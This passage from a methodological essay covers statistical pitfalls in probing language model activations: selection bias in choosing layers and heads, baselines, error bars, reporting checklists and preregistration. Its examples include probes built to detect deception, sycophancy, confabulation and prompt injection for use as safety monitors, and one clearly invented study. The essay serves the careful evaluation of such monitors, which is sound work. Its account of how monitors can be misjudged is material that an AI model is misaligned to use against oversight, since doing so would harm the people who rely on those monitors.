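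To include this error, he added random normal noise with the baseline's standard deviation to every shuffled statistic and counted again. The p-value rose to 0.0745, and he reports no detection. A rough calculation gives a similar p-value. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. Adding the baseline's variance multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1+1.31^2} = 1.65$, so the same difference is now 1.47 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.07.

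The new p-value is approximate. A standard deviation estimated from eight splits is typically off by about a quarter, which would put p anywhere from 0.04 to 0.10. Braun also assumes the baseline's error is independent of the shuffled statistic, although both are computed from some of the same questions. He treats results this close to the threshold as unresolved.

The same problem arises when a researcher subtracts the score of a control task, a smaller model or an untrained network as a baseline. It is safest to recompute the baseline inside every shuffle, with a new random split each time if the baseline depends on one. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can measure how much the baseline varies and widen the shuffled distribution, as Braun did.

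## Claims about where information sits, and fair comparisons

Suppose a researcher picks layer 17 of 32 on validation data, and its probe then scores 0.85 on an untouched test set. The researcher can report that a probe at layer 17 has an accuracy of about 0.85. Many papers also claim that the information is at layer 17, but the test score hardly supports this. The score would be just as high if every layer from 12 to 25 were equally good, and the choice of layer 17 among those 14 would then be due to chance. A claim about location needs a comparison with the other layers, and the scores of neighbouring layers often differ by less than their error.

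### Measuring how stable the location is

The simplest check is to list every layer whose score is within one standard error of the peak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports wider ranges, which include every layer within one standard deviation of the peak, calculated across five cross-validation folds. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions and trained probes at each layer to predict the kind of answer before the model wrote its first word.

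| What the probe predicts | Questions | Peak layer | Peak accuracy | Fold SD | Layers in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is about events after the training cutoff | 784 | 13 | 0.982 | 0.005 | 10–20 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 28 | 0.894 | 0.019 | 16–28 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent events only | 393 | 28 | 0.870 | 0.022 | 20–28 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 18 | 0.824 | 0.031 | 10–28 |
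| Correct or not, older facts | 296 | 18 | 0.848 | 0.038 | 9–28 |
| Correct or not, obscure older facts | 153 | 7 | 0.805 | 0.063 | 1–28 |

For obscure facts, the range covers all 28 layers, and Kazei warns against interpreting the peak at layer 7. A classifier using only simple features of the question's text reached 0.830 on these questions, so there is no sign that any layer adds information beyond what the text already provides.

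The fold standard deviation of 6.3 points measures how much accuracy varies between groups of about 31 questions. The standard error of the five-fold average is 2.8 points, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, so a one-standard-error range could be narrower. Even that is a rough measure, because every layer is tested on the same questions and much of the error cancels when two layers are compared. If exactly one of two layers is right on a share $q$ of the $n$ questions, the standard error of their accuracy difference is about $\sqrt{q/n}$. With $q = 10\%$ and $n = 153$, this is 2.6 points, so two layers chosen in advance would have to differ by about 5 points to be clearly distinguishable. A wide range can therefore mean that the layers are equally good or that there were too few questions to tell them apart.

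Another check is to repeat the selection on different samples and count how often each layer is chosen. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for six language models and three sets of true and false statements, choosing a layer separately in each of five training folds. The same layer was chosen in all five folds for only four of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on the HELM dataset, a different layer was chosen in each fold, so layer 4, which the paper lists as the most frequent choice, was chosen only once.

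These counts probably make the location look more stable than it is, since any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples. Bootstrapping has a similar problem because the resampled scores center on the observed ones. Even if two layers are equally good, the one that scored higher on the original data will also score higher in about 75% of bootstrap samples on average, so a 75% rate may not reflect a real advantage.

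Splitting the examples into two halves avoids the overlap. Huang (2026) did this in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but measured ablation effects instead of probe scores. She switched off one head at a time and recorded how much probability the model lost on the correct word in a copying task. The rank correlation between the heads' effects on the two halves, of 100 examples each, was 0.974. That correlation comes from a single split, and a ranking by probe accuracy would usually be noisier because accuracy only counts right and wrong answers.

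The agreement between halves also shows how much of the spread between heads is real. If the true scores have variance $\tau^2$ and each head's own noise on half the data has variance $\sigma_h^2$, the expected correlation $r$ between the halves, and the real share $R$ of the variance on the full data, are approximately

$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_h^2}, \qquad R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

In the earlier example, the accuracies of 1,024 heads on 100 examples had a standard deviation of 0.06, and the noise alone had a standard deviation of 0.05. The two halves would correlate at 0.18, which gives $R = 0.31$, the same factor by which Tweedie's formula shrank the scores. Here the researcher doesn't need to know the noise variance, and noise common to all heads doesn't affect the correlation.

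Two halves of the data can rank the layers similarly overall and still disagree on which layer is best. Suppose probe scores rise steadily through the lower 16 of 32 layers and then stay the same across the upper 16. If both halves order the lower layers correctly, their rank correlation will be about 0.88 on average, but they will agree on the best layer only one time in 16. How often the halves agree on the best layer or head is therefore also worth reporting. The layer choices in the code-correctness study and the head choices in the demographic study were unstable in this way, although the scores held up well.

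### Choosing a set of heads

Many methods use a set of heads instead of a single one. Li and colleagues (2023), for example, altered the $K$ heads with the highest validation accuracy. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched 1,024 heads of a Llama 2 model using 41 datasets with 100 validation examples each. They usually took the best one or two heads for each dataset and concatenated their activations as input to a final probe. This probe reached about 70% accuracy on types of task not used in the selection, so selection optimism doesn't inflate that figure.

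Which heads belong in such a set is much less certain than the set's test score. In the example with $R = 0.31$, only about 14 of the 50 highest-scoring heads would be among the 50 truly best. If the top 50 were selected separately on each half of the data, the two sets would share about five heads, compared with two or three by chance. Liu and colleagues suspected that only a small fraction of the model's activations carries information about truth. The good performance of a small selected set doesn't establish that, because the heads they left out might do as well.

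Guo and colleagues tested how much the choice of head matters. They took one head from every layer, trained a probe on each and averaged the probes' probabilities. When they chose the head with the highest training AUROC in each layer, the average had an AUROC of 80.8% to 97.5% across nine combinations of model and dataset. Choosing heads at random lowered the AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.7 points, and choosing the lowest-ranked heads lowered it by 0.5 to 3.7 points. Using the top five heads per layer instead of one changed it by at most 0.1 points. Probes on heads within the same layer made similar predictions, with average correlations of 0.65 to 0.75.

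For these datasets, the choice of head hardly matters once the probes are averaged over depth. Individual heads may differ more, since averaging over about 30 layers hides a bad choice in one of them. The result also doesn't show that random heads would work as well for changing the model's behavior. In Huang's experiment, the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the data reduced the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 on the other half. Random sets of five heads reduced it by an average of 0.029, and random sets matched to the same layers by 0.051. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind reached the chosen heads' effect. The models and tasks were different, but information can be easy to read from many heads while only a few have a large effect on the output.

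### What a stable location leaves open

Even a stable peak doesn't show where the model computes the information. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information written at layer 12 can remain readable at layer 25, and later layers may make it easier for a linear probe to find. Kazei's refusal probe peaks at the last layer, and nearly all the refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe mostly detects the word the model is about to write.

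Kazei tested this by pushing the activations along the probe's direction near the end of the network. When the push was 0.9 times the activations' typical length, 97% of the answers that had been wrong now opened with refusal wording, but only 30% ended as refusals. He concludes that the direction controls the opening, and that the earlier computation behind it remains unknown. A second probe, which he trained on the activations before the network's final rescaling step, was equally accurate, but pushing along its direction had half the effect. Probes with equal scores can therefore find directions that differ in how much they affect the answers.

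A ranking can also be repeatable but measure the wrong thing. Huang found that existing code meant to switch off one head instead zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the heads had been mixed. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Even with the correct method, she couldn't show that her chosen heads were specific to copying. Switching them off affected copying more than arithmetic, and the difference was larger than for random heads, but the p-value was 0.078 and rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun.

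Broad claims about location are easier to support because they don't depend on which single layer scored highest. *Character Information in Language Models* tests how well probes can read a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the prompt asks about the letter, a signal appears where the model is about to answer, and it grows with model size. This growth remained when the probes could use only the second half of the network and disappeared when they could use only the first quarter. The study also tried to find the depth at which the late signal begins, but it probed only 12 layers per model, which limits the resolution to about 8% of the depth, and it doesn't treat the estimate as a finding.

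### When one side has more candidates

A comparison is unfair if each side reports its best score and one side searched more candidates. In the earlier table of probes with no signal, the best of 1,024 heads beats the best of 32 layers by about 6 points on 100 examples, or by about 3 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that heads hold more information than layers.

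The same problem affects comparisons between models. In preliminary runs, *Character Information in Language Models* probed every fourth layer and reported the best one. This gives a 16-layer model five candidates, counting the one before the first layer, and a 40-layer model eleven. Larger models are usually deeper, so the extra candidates favour the trend the study reports. The effect would have been small: with 800 examples, an accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.8 between layers, going from five candidates to eleven adds about 0.3 points to the best score. By comparison, over a tenfold increase in model size, the score where the model answers rose by about 9 points relative to the score at the word itself.

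The final method uses 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. It divides the words into three folds and scores each fold at the layer that did best on the other two. The highest score over all layers was 0.001 to 0.019 above this held-out score, depending on the task, and the gap didn't grow consistently with depth. Before seeing the results, the researchers committed to revising their earlier findings if the gap averaged more than 0.03 and its correlation with depth exceeded 0.5. As in the EEG study, the gap reflects both optimism and any difference in quality between the chosen layers.

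The selection isn't fully nested either. With folds A, B and C, when C is the test fold, the layer's score on A comes from a probe trained on B and C, so C's labels influence the choice of layer. The study notes this limitation but doesn't include a nested version. With only 12 layers and a gap of at most 0.019, the remaining bias is probably too small to affect the study's main result.

Baselines often get fewer attempts than probes. Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four classifiers that saw only the question and information about it. He notes that the probe would lead slightly on average even if there were nothing to find, and his shuffled-label runs suggest that leads of around one point mean little. On obscure facts, the probe lost by 2.5 points despite having more attempts.

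A clean test score removes the inflation from both sides, but a method with more candidates can still do better because it had more chances to find a good probe. That advantage is fine if the goal is to learn which search gives the better monitor. To compare the information in two models or two kinds of activation, a researcher should give both sides the same number of sites, settings and seeds. If one side has many more sites, the researcher can draw random subsets of them, repeat the selection on each subset and average the test scores.

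### Does a new method improve the pool?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared methods in a way that doesn't automatically reward extra candidates in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature matches a recognisable concept, which might help a probe learn from few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-9B.

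Their test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", goes like this for each task:

1. Train five ordinary kinds of probe, trying ten settings for each, and choose the settings by validation AUROC. The way of dividing the data for this step depends on how many training examples there are.
2. Choose the kind of probe with the best validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
3. Add the sparse-autoencoder probes to the pool and repeat the choice.
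4. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second.

If the researchers had chosen by test AUROC, adding a method could never have lowered the result, because the maximum of a larger set is at least as high. When the choice is made on validation, a new method can lower the result by winning through luck and then scoring worse on the test set. For example, adding a method that is 5 points worse than its only rival lowers the expected test score by 1.2 points if the validation errors are as large as those in the earlier table for two candidates.

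With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a sparse-autoencoder probe won on validation in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues then reduced the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In these harder conditions, the sparse-autoencoder probes won up to 40 tasks, but adding them still did not improve the average. The test sets had at least 100 examples and averaged 1,945, so noise in the final scores is unlikely to hide a large benefit.

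This test requires validation data that resemble the test data. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random, the validation labels were wrong too, and when they changed the language or style of the test prompts, the validation prompts no longer matched. In these two cases, they therefore compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. They had narrowed down the autoencoders using average test AUROC over all the tasks. Any optimism from that step favours the sparse-autoencoder probes, which still lost, so it doesn't weaken the negative result.

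The choice of layer is a more serious weakness. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the ordinary probes did best there. Critics have objected that a concept may match a few autoencoder features at one layer but not at another. A probe limited to a few features can't make up for a bad layer by combining many weak signals, as an ordinary probe can. The critics suggested adding every method at several layers to the pool. The reply was that this probably wouldn't make a big difference, though it could in principle, and that the fixed layer does somewhat favour ordinary probes.

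The objection is sound, but the proposed remedy adds many candidates to choose from. Five ordinary probes at ten layers each would already make 50, and a validation set with a handful of examples can't rank that many reliably. A simpler first step would be to choose the best layer for each method on 112 of the tasks and use it on the remaining one. Each method would then have a layer that suits it, chosen without the remaining task's validation data, though this wouldn't help if the best layer varies from task to task. Until someone runs such a comparison, the negative result applies most directly to sparse autoencoders at layer 20. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

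### Alternatives to picking one site

Fixing a layer in advance removes selection optimism and leaves all the examples not used for training available for testing, but the layer may be a poor one for the task. In *HalluTracer*, no model had the same most frequently chosen layer for all three datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the layers were 28, 21 and 13. If neighbouring layers score about the same, fixing a layer in the middle of that plateau loses little performance. Where no earlier work shows a plateau, a researcher with a few hundred validation examples will usually do better by choosing among a handful of spaced layers.

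A researcher can also choose the layer by a rule that ignores the labels, such as taking the layer whose activations vary in the most directions. Chance patterns in the labels then can't affect the choice. But a layer with varied activations isn't necessarily good for detecting deception, so the rule needs to have worked on other tasks first. Trying several such rules and keeping the one that gives the best probe would use the labels, as would choosing a layer because its activations form separate clusters in a plot coloured by label.

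A third option is to report the average score over all layers, which requires no choice of layer. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this average beside the test accuracy at the layer with the best validation accuracy. The paper compares five probe-training methods on six models and six datasets, using five random splits for each of the 36 model-dataset pairs. Its own method, also called RAPTOR, is a logistic regression with its penalty strength tuned on validation data. The closest rival was xRFM, a more complex method.

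| | RAPTOR | xRFM | Combinations where RAPTOR leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over layers | 81.85% | 81.88% | 21 of 36 |
| Layer chosen on validation | 86.64% | 86.37% | 16 of 36, with one tie |

Each method has the higher average in one of the two rows but wins fewer of the combinations in that row. This suggests that the two methods are about equally accurate.

The two measures differ more for other methods. On one dataset with Qwen-3B, a logistic regression with a fixed penalty and a simpler probe based on the difference between the class averages had almost the same average over layers, 63.1% and 62.9%. At the chosen layers, the simpler probe led by 77.8% to 73.4%. An average over layers can hide a difference that matters in practice because it includes many layers that nobody would use for a monitor. It also favours networks in which the information appears early, even if a later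 layer in another network is just as good. It works best as a second figure, since one lucky layer can't change it much.

Averaging the probes' outputs, unlike averaging their scores, produces a new detector. Guo and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and averaged the outputs before the sigmoid. This average had a higher held-out AUROC than a single selected layer in all 18 combinations, by 0.55 to 5.15 points, and raised the mean AUROC from 87.5% to 89.7%. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit somewhat, because they chose the single layer by how well its probe separated the training examples, and using a separate validation set might have led them to a better one.

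The improvement is about what partly independent errors would produce. Let $S$ be the difference between a probe's average outputs for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the outputs are roughly normal, AUROC is $\Phi(S/\sqrt{2})$. For $m$ equally good probes whose outputs have a correlation of $r$ within each class, the average has

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/m}}$$

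With 32 layers and $r = 0.8$, an $S$ of 1.40 rises to 1.56, and AUROC rises from 0.839 to 0.865. If some layers are much worse than others, including them can reduce or reverse the benefit.

Learning a weight for each layer added little here, although it should help in theory. With all the training data, fitted weights and equal weights differed by at most 0.72 points. Fitting the weights requires estimates of how every pair of layers varies together, or 528 numbers for 32 layers. With one sixteenth of the training data, fitted weights did worse than equal weights in every combination, by 0.2 to 9.2 points. Adding a penalty to the fit removed most of this loss, but Guo and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the held-out data, so those results are a best case.

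They could also skip choosing heads. Reading the whole residual stream at each layer changed AUROC by at most 0.5 points on two datasets and raised it by 1.8 to 2.3 points on the third. An equal-weight average over layers is therefore a good default for a monitor with few validation examples, though it has to read activations throughout the network. This average shows little about where the information is, but averages over parts of the network can help locate it. Guo and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the layers in nine combinations. Which half did better depended on the model, and the full average beat both halves in all nine.

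## Reporting a probing result, and judging someone else's

Readers usually see only one score from a search that produced hundreds. They can't judge how much of that score is luck unless the researcher reports how the search went.

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates tried, including abandoned ones | Put an upper limit on the selection optimism |
| Which data made each choice (layer, head, penalty, epoch, threshold, seed) | See whether the reported score comes from examples that influenced a choice |
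| Examples and groups in each split | Check the error bar, and judge how noisy the choice was |
| Test score of the probe chosen on validation | Use it as an unbiased estimate |
| Scores at every layer, labelled as descriptive | See whether the winner stands out or sits on a plateau |
| What each seed changed | Judge what agreement between seeds is worth |
| What the "±" is (standard deviation, standard error or interval), and over what | Compare the result with others |
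| Baselines, and how many attempts each had | Check for simpler explanations and unfair comparisons |
| Code, and every candidate's score and predictions | Estimate correlations and redo the calculations |

The number of candidates is the hardest item to reconstruct afterwards. Researchers remember the final grid of layers and penalties but not the pooling method they dropped two months earlier. A script that logs every probe it scores solves this. The count includes any abandoned probe that would have been reported if it had scored high, but not a probe that never ran because of a bug.

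Some researchers also disclose what they dropped before the search. Kazei states that his questions are the third version of the dataset, and that he removed a fifth subject, sports, because the model got none of the 26 sports questions right. Such disclosures show which other results the author could have reported, though a reader can't quantify their effect.

### One invented result, reported two ways

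The following study is invented. Its authors have 600 questions about 200 documents, three per document, and want to predict whether a language model's answer will contain a made-up citation. A full results paragraph could read:

> *This is the full version of an invented example.* We assigned 120 documents (360 questions) to training, 40 (120 questions) to validation and 40 (120 questions) to test. Each set has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. We trained 256 logistic-regression probes, covering 32 layers, four penalty strengths and two ways of pooling tokens. This count includes 128 probes from a pooling method we abandoned because of its validation scores. The probe with the highest validation accuracy (81.7%) was at layer 17. We scored it once on the test set, and it got 91 of 120 questions right (75.8%; 95% interval 67% to 85%, from resampling test documents with the probe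 held fixed). A bag-of-words classifier, whose penalty we chose from four on the same validation set, got 80 right (66.7%). The difference is 9.2 points (95% interval −1 to 20), so we cannot conclude that the probe is more accurate than the bag-of-words classifier. All probes ran to convergence, so the run seed has no effect. Over 20 other divisions of the documents, the same procedure averaged 76% (standard deviation across divisions, 4 points) and chose layers from 13 to 22. We therefore make no claim about where the information is. The appendix plots all layers for description only. Our code and the predictions of all 256 probes are public.

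The same authors could instead have written:

This invented example reports only the maximum: "A linear probe at layer 20 detects made-up citations with 80.8% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 66.7% for a bag-of-words baseline."

Both numbers in the short version are correct. The first is the highest of the 256 test scores, 97 out of 120. The short version would also be easier to publish. But it shows the reader a 14-point lead at a particular layer, when the study's own evidence supports a lead of about 9 points that could be zero, and doesn't single out any layer.

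### Reporting in two papers from 2026

Jung and colleagues report most of the items in the table. They list the layer they chose for each model (22 of 64, 20 of 64, 36 of 60 and 21 of 40). They also plot the test results for every layer, but they call the plot exploratory and don't use it to change their choices. They compute their intervals by resampling whole test stories with the probes, penalties and layers held fixed, and they state that the intervals therefore reflect only the uncertainty from sampling test stories.

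Jung and colleagues were also careful with the baseline. They asked whether activations predict the next story event better than the text so far, and they had two main predictors that used only text. They subtracted the higher of the two text scores from the probe's score and recomputed that maximum in every resample, so any luck in choosing between the baselines counts against the probe. The probe still led by 0.041 to 0.090 in average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive examples first. But they used a single split seed, so a reader can't tell how much the layers or scores would change with another division of the stories.

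Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer well but didn't report their results as well. They picked the layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold. Their rule for ties was to take the earliest layer, which they needed for deception because layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1.000. They also disclose that they used only one of their two kinds of probe to choose the layer, which slightly favours that kind.

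After fixing the layer, they scored five probes on each test set, and their text highlights the best one. On AI Liar, which has 54 examples, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992. Three of the other four also scored above 0.95, so picking the best one probably inflates the result by about 0.01. The larger problem is that a different probe scores best on the other deception set, where it reaches 0.706. Someone building a monitor has to choose one probe before seeing the test data, so a single probe's scores on both sets are more useful. A chart in the paper shows all five probes with their intervals, so a reader can recover most of this information.

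### An error bar from three seeds

A "±" is nearly useless without an explanation of what it means. In the invented study, the same accuracy could be followed by ±4 points (the standard deviation across divisions), ±0.9 (that standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{20}$), or about ±9 (the interval from resampling documents).

For some comparisons, Kazei drew 30 random subsamples and reported the lowest and highest results. The usual rule for a 95% interval, which takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, would select the same two values. But he is careful to call them a range rather than a confidence interval, because they show how much the results vary between subsamples, not how much they would vary with a new set of questions.

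Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, based their intervals on only three seeds. They trained probes on 20 language models with 32 to a million labelled examples, to find out whether a probe's performance is predictable from the size of the model and the number of labels. They measure a probe by its error $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, and find that with a million labels it falls with model size $N$ roughly as

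$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

They trained three seeds for each combination of model, task and number of labels. To get an interval for $\alpha$, they resampled the three seeds of every combination with replacement and refitted the curve. They repeated this 200 times and took the 5th to 95th percentiles of the fitted $\alpha$ values.

Three seeds are too few for a percentile bootstrap. Drawing three seeds with replacement can give only ten different sets, and one draw in nine repeats one seed three times. On average, the bootstrap variance of a mean is two thirds of what it should be, which makes the standard error 18% too small. The percentiles also ignore the uncertainty in a spread estimated from three values. For the mean of a single combination, the resulting 90% interval would be less than half as wide as the standard t-interval. The problem is milder for a curve fitted to seven models,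 because the fit uses 21 runs, but the interval should still be about 30% wider.

The seed interval leaves out sources of error that matter more. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, the seven Qwen2.5 models gave an $\alpha$ of 0.216, with a seed interval of 0.205 to 0.225. Wu and Wei also give a standard error of 0.02 from the scatter of the seven models around the curve, which implies a 90% interval of about 0.18 to 0.26, four times as wide. Neither interval accounts for the choice of test examples. Each task has 36,000 of them, but in the prompt-injection task they come from 1,800 pairs of requests, each placed in ten different wrappers.

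The seeds may also differ very little. Each one draws a different sample of a million training examples, but one dataset, on harmful requests, has only 1,045,342, so any two samples share at least 95% of their examples. The narrow seed interval for $\alpha$ on that task, 0.409 to 0.415, mostly reflects this overlap.

A reader can do these calculations because Wu and Wei report what they need. They explain what a seed changes, state that the intervals reflect only the spread between seeds, and list 39 further models they probed but left out of the main results. For their central claim they used a better method. They predicted the error of larger models from curves fitted to smaller ones, and compared this with assuming the next model would do no better than the last. The curves came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the simple assumption. To get an interval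 for this gap, they resampled the 36 combinations of probe type, task and model family, because predictions within a combination aren't independent. The interval is wide, from 8 to 39 percentage points, but it reflects differences between tasks and model families, which matter most to someone who wants to use the curves on a new model.

### Judging 79 correct answers out of 120

Suppose researchers train one probe on each of 1,024 attention heads, then pick the head whose probe does best on 120 separate, balanced examples. Their paper reports that this probe labels 79 of the 120 correctly (65.8%), with a p-value of 0.0003.

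That p-value is right for one head chosen in advance. A coin toss gets 79 or more right out of 120 with probability 0.00033. For 1,024 independent heads with no signal, the chance that at least one does as well is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00033)^{1024} \approx 0.29$$

If no head carried any information about the label, the best head in such a search would still be expected to score about 65%, and the reported result is hardly better than that.

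The heads' errors are correlated, however, and the stronger the correlation, the more surprising 79 correct answers become:

| Correlation between any two heads' errors | Chance that the best of 1,024 no-signal heads gets at least 79 right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 |

The result is either unremarkable or fairly good evidence of a signal, depending on the correlation, and the reader can't tell which because the paper gives only the best head's score. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the 65.8% figure would be doubtful, because picking the best of 1,024 equally good heads would add about 6.5 points on average.

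To settle the question, a reader can ask for the same probe to be scored, unchanged, on new examples that played no part in the search. If the head's true accuracy is 65.8%, 60 new examples give an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. But the true accuracy is probably lower. At 58%, the same chance requires about 240 examples, so that is the number to ask for.

If the authors can't get new examples, the reader should ask for the 120 labels and every head's predictions on them, a table of 122,880 entries. The probes were trained on other examples, so anyone with this table can run the max-statistic permutation test without refitting them, though the head's accuracy would still be unknown. Without results from either new examples or this test, the paper has done little more than identify a head worth testing.

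### What existing checklists cover

Many conferences already require authors to fill in a checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2021) describes one of the first in wide use, the machine-learning reproducibility checklist. Authors describe their data splits, the range of hyperparameters they considered and how they chose the best configuration, and they report the number of runs and a measure of variation. Complete answers would reveal most of a search over penalties or learning rates.

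*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024), a list of 32 items for scientists who use machine learning, covers selection bias more fully than the other checklists discussed here. Researchers who follow it describe every model they trained and how they selected the ones they report. Taken literally, "every model" includes abandoned probes. Researchers also explain how they kept the test data separate at each step, handled duplicates and related examples, and calculated uncertainty.

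The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, was strongest on error bars. Authors had to state which sources of variation the bars reflect and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. They also had to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. Readers can infer from this that candidates may have been abandoned, but not how many. The Responsible NLP checklist, which authors complete for the main language-processing conferences, has the most direct question about selection, which is whether the results make clear if a figure is a maximum, a mean or a single run.

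None of the four mentions layers or attention heads. Few researchers think of a layer as a hyperparameter, so someone could truthfully complete the hyperparameter item by listing penalties and learning rates, without revealing that the layer was the best of 32 on the test set. The items on seeds are also too weak, because a single fixed seed satisfies them even though Bethard's survey lists it among the risky uses. Conferences could fix most of this by also asking how many sites, settings and seeds were compared, and on which examples.

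### Fixing the layer in advance

Preregistration depends less on honest and complete memories than checklists do, because the researcher writes down the analysis before seeing the results and deposits a dated copy that can't be changed unnoticed.

The strictest version names the layer in advance, so the validation examples aren't needed to choose it and can be used for testing. In the invented study, that would give 240 test questions instead of 120. If the questions were independent, the error bar at 75% accuracy would narrow from ±7.7 to ±5.5 points.

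Registering a layer in advance risks naming a bad one. For separating true from false statements, Wu and Wei found the best layer of each Qwen2.5 model between 64% and 80% of the way up. Using the last layer instead would have raised the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. Someone probing a similar model for the same thing could reasonably register a layer at 70%, but that depth may be wrong for other tasks. In a single Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. Layer 20 is 62.5% of the way up, whereas an earlier study of high-stakes situations, whose training data they reused, had chosen layer 31 of 80 in a larger model, which is 39% of the way up.

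It is usually better to register the rule for choosing the layer and leave the layer itself open until the validation scores are in. The plan then lists the candidate sites and settings, the data split, the measure used to choose among the candidates, how to break ties, the baselines and the one test that follows. This keeps the full protection of a clean test set and prevents a researcher from changing the rule after a disappointing test score. The spelling study described earlier included a smaller commitment of this kind, a threshold set in advance for how large a gap would require revising its findings.

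In exploratory work even a rule can be too restrictive. Researchers often don't know at the start which token to read, how to word the prompts or even how to define the label, and they learn this by looking at results. Bajwa and Poesio hadn't preregistered anything, but an early restriction still limited what they could conclude. When they used their probes' directions to steer the model's behaviour, they left out the probes that read only the last token, partly because such probes had done badly in earlier work. One of those probes then turned out to be the best detector of sycophancy, so they can't tell whether their unusual steering result for sycophancy comes from sycophancy itself or from leaving out that probe.

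A workable compromise is to explore freely on the training and validation examples, then register the plan just before opening the test set. A dated file in a public code repository is enough. If the researcher later departs from the plan, the paper can still include the new analysis, marked as exploratory, as the EEG study did with a validation rule added after the first results were known. Registering the plan doesn't help if the researcher already knows how various probes score on the test set, which is likely with popular public datasets. In that case the plan has to name new test examples.
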